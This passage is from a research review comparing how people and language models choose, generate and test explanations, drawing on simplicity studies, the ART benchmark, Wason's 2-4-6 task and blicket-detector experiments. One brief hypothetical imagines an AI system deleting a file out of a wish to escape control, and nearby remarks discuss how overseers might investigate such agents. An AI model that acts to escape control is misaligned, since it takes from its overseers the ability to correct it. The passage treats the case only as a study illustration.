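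Pooling different models, or giving one model different personas, comes closer to sampling different people. But eight models are a small group, and they probably learned from much of the same text. Researchers could instead ask a model how 100 people's ratings of an item would vary. A model could give the same rating every time and still predict people's disagreement accurately, and researchers need only that prediction for many purposes, such as planning a survey.

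The collider studies avoid this problem because they don't measure spread. Dettki and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, to minimize variation in the answers, and compared patterns across questions. One reasoner can show a pattern such as explaining away, so it makes sense to look for it in one model. But an average over 48 students may not describe any of them. An average gap of 10 points could mean that every student explained away a little, or that a few did so strongly and the rest not at all. A model with a gap of 50 points is unlike the average student but might be very like some of the students. Comparing its answers with each student's would show whether it is.

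In ProbCOPA, models give few ratings near the middle of the scale, which would mean that something could go either way. This is true whether a model's 30 runs are counted as one person or as 30. Each participant rated many items, and together they often chose numbers near the middle, so a typical participant must have done so fairly often. A model treated as one individual would still differ from that participant, because the models rarely chose such numbers on any item.

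## Choosing and producing explanations

The students who judged collider problems didn't have to think of possible causes, because the experimenters had named both of them. Someone who finds a wet lawn has to think of rain and the sprinkler before comparing them. A reasoner can be good at producing explanations but poor at choosing among them, or the reverse.

### From Peirce to inference to the best explanation

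Peirce described abduction as a pattern with three steps. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be unsurprising. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. As Salimi and colleagues recount, Peirce held that deduction proves what must be the case, while abduction only suggests what may be. He also called abduction the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas. This claim is hard to reconcile with the pattern, because A already appears in the second step, so anyone who follows the pattern must have thought of A beforehand.

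In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman described "inference to the best explanation", in which a person accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any competing hypothesis. For example, a broken boiler would explain a cold radiator, but if the other radiators are hot, a stuck valve explains it better. Peter Lipton later added a stage for producing the hypotheses, and Salimi and colleagues use the resulting two-stage process.

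Philosophers disagree about what makes one explanation better than another, but three criteria come up repeatedly. Scope is how much of the evidence a hypothesis explains. Simplicity is how little it assumes, which psychologists often measure by counting causes. Fit is how strongly the hypothesis would lead us to expect the evidence.

Two of these criteria correspond roughly to terms in Bayes' rule. *Explainable agency* (2024), a paper on preferences for simple and complex explanations, notes that simplicity is usually a good guide to P(h), the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives. Complexity can be a guide to fit, P(e | h), because several causes have more chances than one to produce each part of the evidence. The criteria can therefore conflict, and psychologists have tested what people do when this happens.

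### How much people value simplicity

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien called Treda, who had sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms. Two other diseases each caused one of them, so having both diseases would also explain both symptoms. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

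That choice is reasonable if all three diseases are about equally rare, since catching one is then more likely than catching two. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, 610 had one of the other two and 620 had the other. If aliens catch these diseases independently, the probability of having both of the other diseases is (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the single disease. Over a third of the students still chose the single disease.

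A third experiment gave another 108 students no numbers. They learned how common each disease was by watching a series of screens that showed which aliens had tested positive. The table gives the percentage who chose the single disease in the versions that both experiments used.

| Probability of the single disease compared with the pair | Students given numbers | Students shown examples |
|---|---|---|
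| 15 times as high | 94% | 96% |
| Nine tenths as high | 89% | 59% |
| Half as high | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as high | 39% | 41% |

The students did take probability into account, since fewer chose the single disease as it became less likely. Lombrozo estimated that those who saw numbers behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as probable as the other. If the pair is twice as likely according to the numbers, the odds in favour of the single disease fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. That is a probability of 67 per cent, and 67 per cent of the students chose the single disease in that version.

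Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have affected what some students remembered. About 7 per cent of the aliens had the single disease. When that disease was half as likely as the pair, students who chose it estimated on average that 19 per cent of aliens had it, while the others estimated 8 per cent. Lombrozo argues that the choice caused the error, because these students judged the other diseases accurately and overestimated this one only when it was an unlikely explanation.

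The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the arithmetic for the students. When the pair of diseases was one and a half times as likely as the single disease, 61 per cent chose the single disease, but only 17 per cent did once she added that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a smaller effect, and 46 per cent still chose the single disease. People may therefore use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they haven't worked out.

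People's preference for simple explanations also depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the preference strongest when one or two causes explained two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when two causes together produced one effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement of causes. It would therefore be a mistake to judge models by a fixed rule that people prefer simple explanations.

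Qualities other than simplicity also affect belief. Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach reported in 2015 that people's ratings of how well a hypothesis explained the evidence helped predict how much they changed their belief in it, even after accounting for the probabilities.

### Explanations that predict things nobody has checked

An explanation may also imply effects that nobody has looked for. In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) call the number of such effects the explanation's latent scope. In one of their problems, the spell Delimenta causes lumps and spots, and the spell Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, and nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. The task is to decide which spell hit him.

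If both spells are equally common and always produce all their symptoms, Daryl would have the lumps either way, so by Bayes' rule the two spells remain equally probable. Yet when 30 people wrote down the most satisfying explanation for problems like this, 72 per cent of their answers named the spell with fewer symptoms and 7 per cent named the other. In a later version, 26 people learned that the spells were equally common and had to choose the more likely one. They chose the spell with fewer symptoms 80 per cent of the time.

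To check whether people had assumed that Daryl had no bumps because nobody mentioned any, Khemlani and colleagues asked another group how likely the unmentioned symptoms were. For symptoms that only one spell could cause, the average rating was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so people did not treat "unknown" as "absent". The preference for narrow explanations also appeared with everyday events. When people were asked why George dyed his hair black and then shaved his head, they could choose that he disliked the colour or that he was having a mid-life crisis, which might explain many other things too. Across ten such events, they chose the narrow explanation 64 per cent of the time.

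Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, argues that this preference appears only under narrow conditions, such as when people must choose one of two explanations. Khemlani and colleagues also found it when people rated each spell separately, but the average ratings differed by only 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

If the preference is real, it could affect how people judge AI systems. Suppose a system deletes a file it should have kept. A misread instruction would explain only the deletion, whereas a wish to escape control would also predict other acts that nobody has looked for. Someone who prefers narrow explanations would lean towards the misread instruction even if both causes were equally common.

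Researchers do not seem to have given language models either Lombrozo's or Khemlani's problems. The survey by Salimi and colleagues, which classifies about 60 works up to February 2026, does not appear to include such a study. The study would be easy to run, since the problems are short and the human results are available. A researcher could estimate how strongly a model favours the single disease and compare that with the students' four to one. The diseases and symptoms would need new names, because Treda probably appears in many models' training data.

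### The ART story test

The best-known test of abduction in language models is ART, which Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues published in 2020. Each item gives the beginning and end of a short story and two hypotheses about what happened in between. One item begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The first hypothesis is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone, and the second, which is correct, is that Alec's phone started ringing during a performance.

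The researchers took the beginnings and endings from a collection of everyday stories. One group of people wrote hypotheses that connected them, and another group edited a hypothesis as little as possible to make it wrong. The researchers then used BERT, an early language model, to select the pairs of hypotheses in which the right answer was hardest to identify. This step, called adversarial filtering, removes items that a program could solve from superficial clues, such as words that appear more often in wrong answers. It may also favour items in which both hypotheses are reasonable, because the right answer is hard to identify in those too.

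In 2020 the best model scored 68.9 per cent on ART, compared with 91.4 per cent for people. Salimi and colleagues recently tested 11 models on ART and several other tasks that involve choosing an explanation. In e-CARE the model chooses between everyday causes or effects, and in DDXPlus it ranks possible diagnoses for a patient. True Detective and the murder stories in MuSR are longer mysteries with scattered clues.

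| Task | Best score | Model | People (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 87% | GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 | 91% |
| e-CARE | 88% | GPT-5.4 | 92% |
| DDXPlus (first choice correct) | 80% | GPT-5.4 | not reported |
| True Detective | 43% | GPT-5.4 | 47% |
| MuSR murders | 68% | GPT-4o | 92% |

The models are now close to people on the short tasks but far behind on MuSR. These scores come from a single, direct prompt for each task.

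The human score on ART is also less certain than it looks. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 160 ART test items to 120 people, mainly to see whether people and models spend longer on the same items. The participants averaged 78.8 per cent. Arthur used only items whose two hypotheses differed in length by at most one word, and asked people to answer as quickly as they could without losing accuracy, so the items may have been harder and the answers more hurried. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, took the same items with similar instructions. Arthur's figures imply that it got about 89 per cent right, ten points more than the average participant. Whether models have caught up with people on ART therefore depends on which human baseline we use.

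### Producing an explanation without a list

The medical task gives the clearest comparison between choosing and producing. GPT-5.4 put the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time when it ranked a list it was given, but 63 per cent of the time when it had to suggest diagnoses without one. GPT-4o fell from 96.7 to 59 per cent. Some of the drop may come from strict marking, since another model judged whether each suggested disease matched the right one, but the difference is large. A doctor who asks a model to choose among three suspected diseases may get a much better answer than one who asks what is wrong with the patient.

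The comparison is less clear on ART. Explanations written by GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 70B were each judged better than the human-written ones in 71 per cent of comparisons, but the judge was again a language model and may be biased toward text written by language models. ART's everyday stories also allow many acceptable explanations, whereas each patient in DDXPlus has a particular disease.

Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three earlier studies that tested deduction, abduction and induction. Median accuracy was 80 per cent for deduction, 42.5 for abduction and 29 for induction. Many models that did well on deduction scored below 50 per cent on abduction. The pooled studies used different datasets for each kind of reasoning, so the gap may partly reflect how hard each dataset was. A fairer comparison would use the same sentences for deduction and abduction.

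### Turning a deduction around

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, made that comparison by rearranging syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, such as "All A are B; C is A; so C is B". Peirce had pointed out that swapping the second premise with the conclusion turns such a deduction into an abduction. In one of the problems, the rule is that everything that was in the bag is white, and the observation is that these balls are white. The model must choose the best explanation: the balls were in the bag, they were not in the bag, or neither is a good explanation. The right answer is that they were in the bag, because the rule and that hypothesis together would explain the colour. This inference affirms the consequent, as does inferring rain from wet grass.

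There are 216 abduction problems and 216 matching deduction problems. The table shows how often four older models were right, with and without eight solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Abduction | Deduction | Abduction, with examples | Deduction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42% | 72% | 29% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 53% | 75% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 44% | 29% | 50% |
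| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 34% | 30% | 46% |

All four models did worse on abduction. "Neither" is the right answer to half of the abduction problems, so always answering "neither" would score 50 per cent, higher than every model except Llama 3 70B with examples. Without examples, GPT-4 never chose "neither" on the 108 problems where that was the correct answer.

Each of those 108 problems has an option that must be true but doesn't explain the observation. For example, suppose that everything that was in the bag is white and that these balls are not white. It follows that the balls were not in the bag, but Abe and colleagues count this option as wrong because it doesn't explain why the balls aren't white. We can work out from the study's error counts that GPT-4 chose this kind of option in 103 of the 108 problems. On the other 108 problems, where one option does explain the observation, it found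 the explanation 90 times.

So GPT-4 could usually recognize an explanation, but it tended to choose a valid deduction when there was one. That is a failure for anyone who needs to know why something happened, though it is different from being unable to reason back to a cause. The instructions, which were to choose the most reasonable hypothesis "from a logical perspective", may have contributed. The models could also write only ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room for a chain of thought.

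Abe and colleagues also looked for belief bias by comparing believable rules, such as "all people that had a fun time are smiling", with rules that contradict common sense. Without examples, GPT-4 solved 47 per cent of the abduction problems with believable rules and 35 per cent with unbelievable ones. The other three models also did worse on the unbelievable rules, by 5 to 15 points. This effect is related to the one in the classic human experiments but not quite the same, because in those the conclusion was hard to believe rather than the rule. There were only 66 problems of each type, so GPT-4's gap amounts to eight problems.

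Abe and colleagues didn't test people, but they expect people to do better on abduction than on deduction because abduction is more common in everyday life. They may be right about ordinary questions, but many people told that the balls aren't white might also reply that the balls weren't in the bag.

### Finding the simplest hypothesis

In all the syllogism problems, the model only has to choose an answer. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) had models write their own hypotheses and measured how simple those hypotheses were. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler explanation.

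A program generates each problem by building a tree of categories with invented names, each with members and properties, and hiding some of the facts about them. It then adds observations that the hidden facts would explain and turns everything into English, which GPT-4o rewrites to sound more natural. In one small problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists, Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. The observations are that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all "rainy", and the hidden fact is that dalpists are rainy. Inferring this is induction. The benchmark mixes such problems with abductive ones, in which the model has to infer which category someone belongs to.

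Sun and Saparov score an answer in three ways. It is weakly correct if it explains every observation and strongly correct if it exactly matches the hidden facts. The third score, quality, measures how much work each hypothesis does:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hidden fact)

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the proofs of the observations. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero.

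Suppose there are three hidden facts: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. The proofs use each fact three times. A model finds the first two but replaces the third with separate statements about rats and squirrels, then adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses are used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times. That is an average of two uses each, compared with three for the hidden facts, so the quality is 2/3. The answer explains everything but has more hypotheses than it needs.

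The problems grow quickly as the tree gains levels. These are the averages for problems with several hidden facts.

| Levels in the tree | Facts given | Observations | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 47 | 20 | 6.6 |

With one hidden fact and one level, every model was right more than 80 per cent of the time, even by the stricter measure. With several hidden facts, every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80 per cent accuracy at one level to below 50 at two. The number of hidden facts hardly changes between those levels, so the difficulty must come mainly from working out how the categories relate. At four levels, all the models still explained every observation in at least 20 per cent of problems, but they rarely found the simplest explanation.

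The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did consistently better than Llama 3 70B. On small trees they often explained every observation, but they matched the hidden facts noticeably less often, and this gap was wider on larger trees. Typical mistakes included reversing a relation (writing that all mammals are cats), adding a rule that a broader rule already covered, and repeating an observation as though it explained itself. Eight solved examples from trees of the same size helped on the larger trees, but examples from the smallest trees made little difference.

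Sun and Saparov conclude that models don't match human-level parsimony, but they never asked people to solve the problems. Instead, three annotators chose the best of three hypotheses for 100 questions, and the quality score matched the majority's choice 79 per cent of the time. Choosing the shortest hypothesis matched it only 51 per cent of the time, so the score captures more than length. However, the instructions told the annotators to prefer concise hypotheses. Their choices show that people can apply this standard when asked, but not that they would apply it unprompted or could find the simplest hypothesis in a tree with 47 facts.

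### When several explanations are reasonable

Most of these benchmarks accept only one answer, although abductive problems often have several plausible ones. In the renaissance fair example, Alec might well have jumped up in front of everyone at the wrong moment, forcing the performers to pretend it was planned. The phone is a better explanation because it is more obviously out of place, but a model that chooses the jump gets no more credit than one that answers at random.

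Arthur's results suggest that some of the official answers are disputable. On items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people chose the official answer only 48.7 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Some of these items may be hard for both people and models, while in others the hypotheses may be about equally plausible. If one item in ten has two equally good answers, even a perfect reasoner can expect to match the official answer only 95 per cent of the time, and a difference of four points between models and people is weak evidence that either reasons better.

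Written explanations are harder still to mark against one answer. In UNcommonsense, the task is to explain unlikely outcomes in everyday situations. When Salimi and colleagues scored the answers by how closely they resembled reference explanations, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first and GPT-5.4 came second to last. When a judge compared each answer with one written by a crowd worker, GPT-5.4 won 84 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 won 54.5 per cent. A good explanation unlike the references would score badly on resemblance. The problem also arises in formal logic, as in ProofWriter, where the task is to supply a missing fact that would make a conclusion provable. The best model's accuracy was only 21.5 per cent, and Salimi and colleagues suggest this is partly because several different facts could often make the conclusion provable.

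Simplicity doesn't always settle which answer is best, as the example of the rainy dalpists shows. "Dalpists are rainy" is the shortest explanation, but it also implies that gergits are rainy, and nobody has observed a gergit. A more cautious reasoner could say only that rompuses and sarpers are rainy and treat Jerry as a separate case. That answer is longer but predicts fewer unobserved effects, and people in Khemlani's experiments preferred explanations that did so. It would pass on Sun and Saparov's weak score but lose credit on their other two. Looking at a single gergit could rule out the broader hypothesis, but the model has to answer from the observations it is given.

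## Finding a hidden rule by testing

An investigator could go and look at a gergit instead of only reading the evidence. When everything known so far fits two hypotheses, an investigator can look for new evidence that distinguishes them. But what investigators find depends on what they think to try, and someone who tries only things that suit a favourite hypothesis may never see anything that contradicts it. To test hypotheses about an AI agent in this way, an overseer needs more than the log, such as the ability to replay an episode with one detail changed.

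### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other sets of three numbers, gave a reason for each, and learned whether it fitted. When they felt sure, they announced the rule. A run might go like this:

| Numbers tested | Participant's idea at that point | Should they fit, on that idea? | Wason's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
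| 8-10-12 | Even numbers rising by two | Yes | They fit |
| 20-22-24 | Even numbers rising by two | Yes | They fit |
| 3-5-7 | Even numbers rising by two | No | They fit |
| 1-7-20 | Any numbers rising by two | No | They fit |
| 9-5-1 | Any increasing numbers | No | They don't fit |

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The first two tests, 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, could not distinguish this rule from the participant's idea because they fit both. The participant made progress only by trying 3-5-7, which did not fit the idea.

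*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only six of the 29 people got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 found it eventually. Those six had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their current idea for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the people whose first announcement was wrong. Psychologists took this as a classic case of confirmation bias.

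### When testing positive cases makes sense

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that much of this behaviour is better described as positive testing, or trying cases that should fit the rule if the hypothesis is true. A positive test can still refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule, as Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) set out in *FALSIFYBENCH*.

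| The hypothesis is | Example hypothesis | Example of a true rule | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Even numbers rising by two | Increasing numbers | Negative only |
| Too broad | Increasing numbers | Even numbers rising by two | Positive only |
| Partly right | Even numbers | Increasing numbers | Either |
| Completely wrong | Decreasing numbers | Increasing numbers | Either |

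Wason's task falls in the top row, because 2-4-6 suggests a much narrower rule than the real one. Everyday problems are often different. Suppose one boiler in a hundred leaks, and an engineer suspects a certain type of valve. If the engineer inspects boilers with that valve and finds most of them dry, that is strong evidence against the idea. Boilers with other valves will nearly all be dry whether the idea is right or wrong, so the engineer would learn very little by inspecting them one by one. A preference for positive tests is therefore a fault only where the hypothesis is likely to be too narrow.

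### Models on number and word rules

Jhaveri and colleagues gave eight models a version of Wason's task. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning, giving eleven sets of results. Each of the 80 games starts with three numbers that fit four plausible rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, include both positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of 3. On each of 45 turns, the model states its current guess, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit the hidden rule.

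They also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first, "think in opposites", is to take a property of the last test and try numbers with the opposite property. The second, "dual goal", is to find two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. The answer to each test is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so numbers that break one rule are an example of the other. The table shows the share of games solved for six of the eleven, with the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests in brackets.

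| Model | No extra instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

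Without extra instructions, all eleven ratios were below 1, so every model preferred positive tests. Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games. But reasoning helped Qwen3 32B solve more games while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Solving the games evidently takes more than trying negative cases.

Jhaveri and colleagues report that the instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent. Their detailed results show that these averages cover only the six runs with reasoning. In the five runs without it, average success rose from 19 to 25 per cent with "think in opposites" but fell to 13 per cent with "dual goal". The instructions may also work partly by making tests more varied. "Think in opposites" raised QwQ's success by nine points while barely changing its ratio, and GPT-4o's ratio fell.

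The habit can carry over to other tasks. After Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on its own reasoning from the "think in opposites" games, it solved more number games without the instruction. When told that an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it also eventually solved 60 per cent of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 33 per cent before the fine-tuning. The gains for the 32B model were too small to rule out chance.

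Gemini's 73 per cent is not directly comparable with the 72 per cent of Wason's participants who eventually found his rule, because no one gave the models' games to people. The models had sixteen rules to find rather than one, and a game counted as solved if any of a model's 45 guesses was right, even if the model later guessed a different rule.

FALSIFYBENCH replaces the numbers in Wason's task with words, partly because models have probably read about 2-4-6. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and has to discover the rule, "animals". The examples are all vertebrates, so the obvious guesses are too narrow, as in the original. The player has 20 turns. Across 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat scored highest of the 12 models, at 75 per cent, followed by gpt-oss-120b at 68 per cent. GPT-5-Nano scored 12 per cent.

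GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests only 27 per cent of the time. It ran nearly three disconfirming tests for each confirming one, well above the ratio of 1.79 for Wason's most successful participants, though on a different task. Models without reasoning used positive tests 66 to 82 per cent of the time. Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5-Mini label how each hypothesis related to the true rule. For nearly all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns, so negative tests were the right choice there. The same models might look less impressive in games where the obvious guess is too broad.

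The strongest models often failed for another reason, which was that they did not think of the right hypothesis. Good tests can eliminate a bad hypothesis, but the player still has to think of a better one. In 92 per cent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had considered at least one hypothesis about spelling, such as that every word begins with the same letter.

### The blicket detector

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. The machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Any one blicket is enough under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires all the blickets together.

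Suppose neither object A nor object B activates the machine alone, but it lights up with A and C on it, and also with all three. Perhaps C is the only blicket, or perhaps A and C are both blickets and the rule is "and". Trying C alone would show which is true, but in the original experiments people could only watch. They had first seen the same machine working with other objects. When that earlier evidence pointed to an "and" rule, 4-year-olds tended to conclude that A was a blicket, while adults mostly stuck with an "or" rule, as GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*.

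Young children are not especially efficient testers, though. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five play with an on-screen detector and three objects. On average, the children lit the detector within half a minute and kept experimenting for minutes more. They repeated combinations and varied the order of the objects, although order did not affect the detector. Afterwards, they were more likely to identify a blicket correctly than to mistake another object for one, but they made many mistakes. Their advantage over adults is that they more readily accept an unusual rule once the evidence supports it.

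### Why models miss "and" rules

GX-Chen and colleagues turned the detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, had up to 32 steps to put objects on the detector or take them off, one at a time, before identifying the blickets. They did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules.

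"And" rules are not harder to discover in principle. Under an "or" rule, a tester can try each object alone, and every blicket will light the machine. Under an "and" rule, a tester can put everything on and remove one object at a time, and the light will go out whenever the missing object is a blicket. People who try only single objects will see nothing happen under an "and" rule. An ideal tester avoids this trap by choosing the test with the greatest expected information gain. If all the remaining hypotheses are equally likely, the gain from a test is

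information gain = log₂(hypotheses left before the test / hypotheses left after it)

In the example with A, B and C, two hypotheses remain, so trying C alone gives one bit of information and trying A and C again gives none. A program that always chose the best next step needed 12.7 steps on average to solve "and" games with eight objects and 14.6 to solve "or" games.

The models had trouble both gathering evidence and interpreting it. GX-Chen and colleagues showed this by giving them the observations that the ideal program had collected. On "and" rules, all the models did better with these than with observations that GPT-4o had collected, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. In one wrong answer, GPT-4o wrote that one of the two blickets had lit the machine by itself, which had never happened, and concluded that the other was not a blicket. An overseer that misremembered a log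 in this way would seem to have evidence for the explanation it already favoured.

The models also answered like adults in the watching experiment, mostly favouring "or" even after evidence for "and". GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from text written by adults, but did not test that idea.

To remedy this, they had the model write many hypotheses as short programs. The computer deleted every hypothesis that conflicted with an observation, and the model picked actions to eliminate more. With enough hypotheses, GPT-4o did as well on "and" rules as on "or" rules. Part of the improvement may have come from the prompt, which told the model to consider rules that need one blicket and rules that need all of them. The "Think in opposites" prompt also helped some models on the detector. In Jhaveri and colleagues' version, which included a third type of rule, it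 raised the score of Qwen3 32B, with reasoning enabled, from 57 to 86 per cent.

Neither remedy deals with a rule that changes halfway through. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a detector whose rule changes in this way. The researchers added a second model to check for a rule that had worked and then stopped working. When it found one, the system told Sonnet that the rule appeared to have changed, which kept Sonnet from settling too early on the old rule. But the hard part of defeasible reasoning is noticing that a conclusion no longer holds, and the second model did this for Sonnet, using a question the researchers had written specifically for this kind of change.

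### Adults and models on the same detector

Adults do much better with "and" rules when they can run their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues gave 306 adults a detector with four objects and a new name, so that nobody would recognize the task. A third chose their own tests. Another third each watched a recording of one of these people's tests and results. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's tests. Half of each group had an "and" rule and half an "or" rule. The scores for the "and" rule were as follows.

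| Group | Found exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched someone else's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests, saw other results | 12% | 57% |

Those who watched had the same evidence as those who tested, so better evidence cannot explain the 24-point gap. Samiei and colleagues argue that people learn most when a result answers a question they had in mind. Watching may also be dull, and bored people miss things. The third group's very low score is harder to interpret, because someone who proposes one test and sees the result of another could easily mistake it for the result of their own. All three groups did better with the "or" rule, and those who chose their own tests still did best.

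Six models then played the same game 24 times with each rule, choosing their own tests. To succeed, a player had to get both the objects and the rule right.

| | Success with "or" | Success with "and" | Tests used when successful with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their tests | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
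| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 4% | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both types of rule, and GPT-5-mini did about as well. The other four models were well behind on "and" rules. DeepSeek-R1 solved every "or" game but only a third of the "and" games, a much wider gap than people showed. Unlike the adults, the models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. The 24 games used only six different pairs of objects, four times each, so GPT-5's 92 per cent rests on less evidence than the number of games suggests.

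Samiei and colleagues say that the best human explorers still lead on "and" rules. They compared the models with six top participants, who had to have solved the problem to be included, so their perfect score is little evidence of an advantage. These six moved quickly from single objects to well-chosen combinations and needed only 8.5 tests on average, whereas GPT-5 needed 10.4 in the games it won. But this compares the best few people with all of GPT-5's wins, and GPT-5's six quickest wins might have taken just as few tests. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini used even fewer tests when they won, though they usually lost. The remaining human lead is therefore in solving the problem reliably with few tests, and only a handful of people have it.

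### Learning a rule from examples

Much older models come close to human accuracy when someone else supplies the examples. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used 112 rules from an earlier experiment in which about 22 people saw each list of examples. Participants inferred the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from coloured shapes of different sizes. They labelled a few objects at a time and saw the correct labels before the next set, for about 75 objects in all. Loo and colleagues gave the models the same lists in words and compared accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

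| | Simple rules, such as "blue or small" | Rules that compare objects, such as "the only blue one" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95% | 75% |

GPT-4 was much worse at stating the rule. Its final statement was correct for 44 per cent of the 34 simple rules and for none of the 78 rules that compare objects. It had particular trouble with "xor" rules, which require one property or the other but not both. For "circle xor blue", it proposed a rule that picked out circles that were either large and green or medium and yellow, which matched 71 per cent of the labels it had seen.

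A wrong rule can therefore predict most cases correctly. GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96 per cent of the time on the simple rules, so it was mostly applying the rule it gave, which was only approximately correct. Exposing the error takes a test case whose label differs under the stated rule and the true rule, such as a small green circle, but the participants and models could not ask for one. We don't know whether people could have stated the rules better, because the original researchers found people's descriptions too vague to analyse.

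### Weighing scientific evidence

Scientific evidence is rarely clear-cut. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on hypotheses from three areas of biology, such as whether a particular drug makes a particular gene less active in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Its estimate is then compared with the result of a real experiment that it hasn't seen.

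Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol would assign the higher probability to the true one about three times in four. But measured by average squared error, neither model's probabilities were significantly better than assigning 50 per cent to every hypothesis.

The main problem was that the models' probabilities were too low. Igoe and colleagues had chosen the hypotheses so that exactly half were true, but most drugs don't affect most genes, so low probabilities might be sensible for someone who didn't know how the hypotheses were chosen. Telling the models to start from 50 per cent improved their probabilities a little but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

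The starting point can't explain how the models reacted to each new result. Igoe and colleagues measured a reaction by the change in log-odds:

weight of evidence = log[p_after / (1 − p_after)] − log[p_before / (1 − p_before)]

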